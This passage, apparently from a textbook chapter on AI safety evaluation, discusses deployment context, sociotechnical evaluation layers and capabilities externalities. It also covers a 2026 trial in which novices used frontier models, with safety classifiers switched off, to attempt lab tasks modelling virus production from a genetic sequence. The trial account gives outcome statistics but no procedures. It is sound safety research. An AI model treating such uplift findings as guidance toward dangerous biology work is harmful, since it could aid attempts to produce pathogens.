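The multiplication signs only mean that the three factors interact. The owner of a chemical plant can reduce the risk from a leak by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). A capability profile mostly describes the hazard. The other two factors depend on the deployment, and a company can often change them without modifying the model. One standard way is to follow the principle of least privilege and give an agent only the permissions it needs for its task.

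Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, organise this context into layers. They use false information as an example:

| Layer | What evaluators study | Questions about false information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | The system and its technical parts | How often does the system state something false? |
| Human interaction | People using the system for a real purpose | Do they believe it? Does a label warn them? |
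| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the natural environment | Does trust in shared media fall? Can fact-checkers limit the damage? |

Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and a finding in one can be an early sign of trouble in the next. For example, if a system works badly for some groups of users, its wider effects may be unequal too.

Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the available safety evaluations in October 2023 and found that most were in the capability layer. Coverage was patchy even there, since 60 of the 83 evaluations of stereotyping and similar harms covered only text. The counts are now three years old, but a likely reason for the imbalance still applies. A benchmark runs automatically, while a study of hospital staff takes volunteers, permission and time.

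Suppose two hospitals use the same model to draft 1,000 discharge letters each, and 20 letters in each batch contain a serious mistake. Staff at one hospital have time to read carefully and catch 18 of the mistakes, while rushed staff at the other catch 10. The second hospital's patients receive five times as many letters with serious mistakes, even though the model's capability profile is the same at both.

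A useful release decision specifies the users, tools, permissions and the person who checks the output. A company can test that arrangement in a pilot and should review it when any part changes.

Pilots are much less help with systemic effects, some of which appear only when millions of people use a system. Weidinger and colleagues suggest forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies as a first guide. Both are weak evidence, so most of the evidence has to come from monitoring after release.

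### From ability to harm

A model can know a great deal about a dangerous subject without enabling anyone to do anything dangerous. The best way to find out whether it does enable people is to give them the model and see what they achieve. Carro and colleagues class such studies as impact evaluations, separate from capability evaluations, because the studies measure how the model's help affects people.

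*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

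The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The group with models did somewhat better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis combined all five tasks and estimated that the models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the models modestly reducing the chance of success or greatly increasing it.

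Leading models already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, so this result is far from what one would expect from those benchmarks. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. First, benchmark questions use expert language, whereas novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the tasks. Second, the participants may have used the models badly. About 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although heavier use did not predict success in growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

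The trial was too small for its headline result to prove that language models give novices no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

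The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or carry out a complete project, so they avoided some of the hardest obstacles. But they had no expert colleagues, could work only during fixed sessions and had just four hours of training in using the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

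The other problem is that the newest models in the trial came out in August 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The result is good evidence that a high benchmark score did not translate directly into successful laboratory work in mid-2025, but a developer can't use it to clear a model released in late 2026. That would take new trials with current models. Because so few novices finish, these trials should record how far each person gets as well as who completes the work.

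### Whether better measurement speeds up AI

Researchers who measure capabilities for safety reasons may also help developers increase them. Grey and Segerie describe how each new benchmark in computer vision gave the field its next target. Once systems could read handwritten digits, researchers introduced a benchmark of small color photographs, and then one with more than a million images in 1,000 categories.

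A capability profile could guide developers even better than an ordinary benchmark, because it shows which ability a model lacks. They could also use ADeLe's rubrics to collect training material at the level where the model starts to fail.

Hendrycks and Mazeika call side effects of this kind *capabilities externalities*. They propose testing for them by measuring how much a method advances a safety goal, then how much it improves general capability. Their example is detecting unusual inputs. More accurate image models also tend to be better at this, so a method that only raises accuracy makes a model no safer than it would have become anyway. A method passes if it improves detection with little effect on accuracy. *Safetywashing* later applied similar reasoning to whole benchmarks.

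The test does not fit capability measurement very well, because measuring a model doesn't change it. Any effect comes later, from what developers do with the results. Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire for safety researchers is more useful here. It asks how the work might speed up general capabilities, whether it advances tasks that capability researchers already work on, and whether general cognitive ability strongly predicts the skill in question. The answer to the last two questions would probably be "yes" for a scale that measures logical reasoning, but not for one that measures staying within one's permissions.

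The main reply to the objection is that companies deploy systems whether or not anyone has measured them well. For commercial reasons, developers already run private tests to find their models' weaknesses. They therefore learn little from public measurement, but customers and regulators learn a lot from it. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that capability research is not neglected, and argue that safety researchers should therefore leave it to others. The same fact suggests that a safety researcher's accidental contribution to capabilities will usually be small.

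This reply is convincing for tests of a finished model, since the alternative is to release the same model knowing less about it. It is weaker for large sets of graded questions that a developer could train on. Evaluators can publish their methods and scores but keep the questions private, which also keeps the scores valid. Secrecy has drawbacks, though, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report on research speed showed.

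Measuring capabilities could also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the worry that safety work would lead companies to deploy models earlier. They replied that many companies had no credible safety effort, so false confidence was a problem to guard against later. Now that leading developers routinely test capabilities, a model with a reassuring profile may reach users sooner, and with fewer safeguards, than an untested one.
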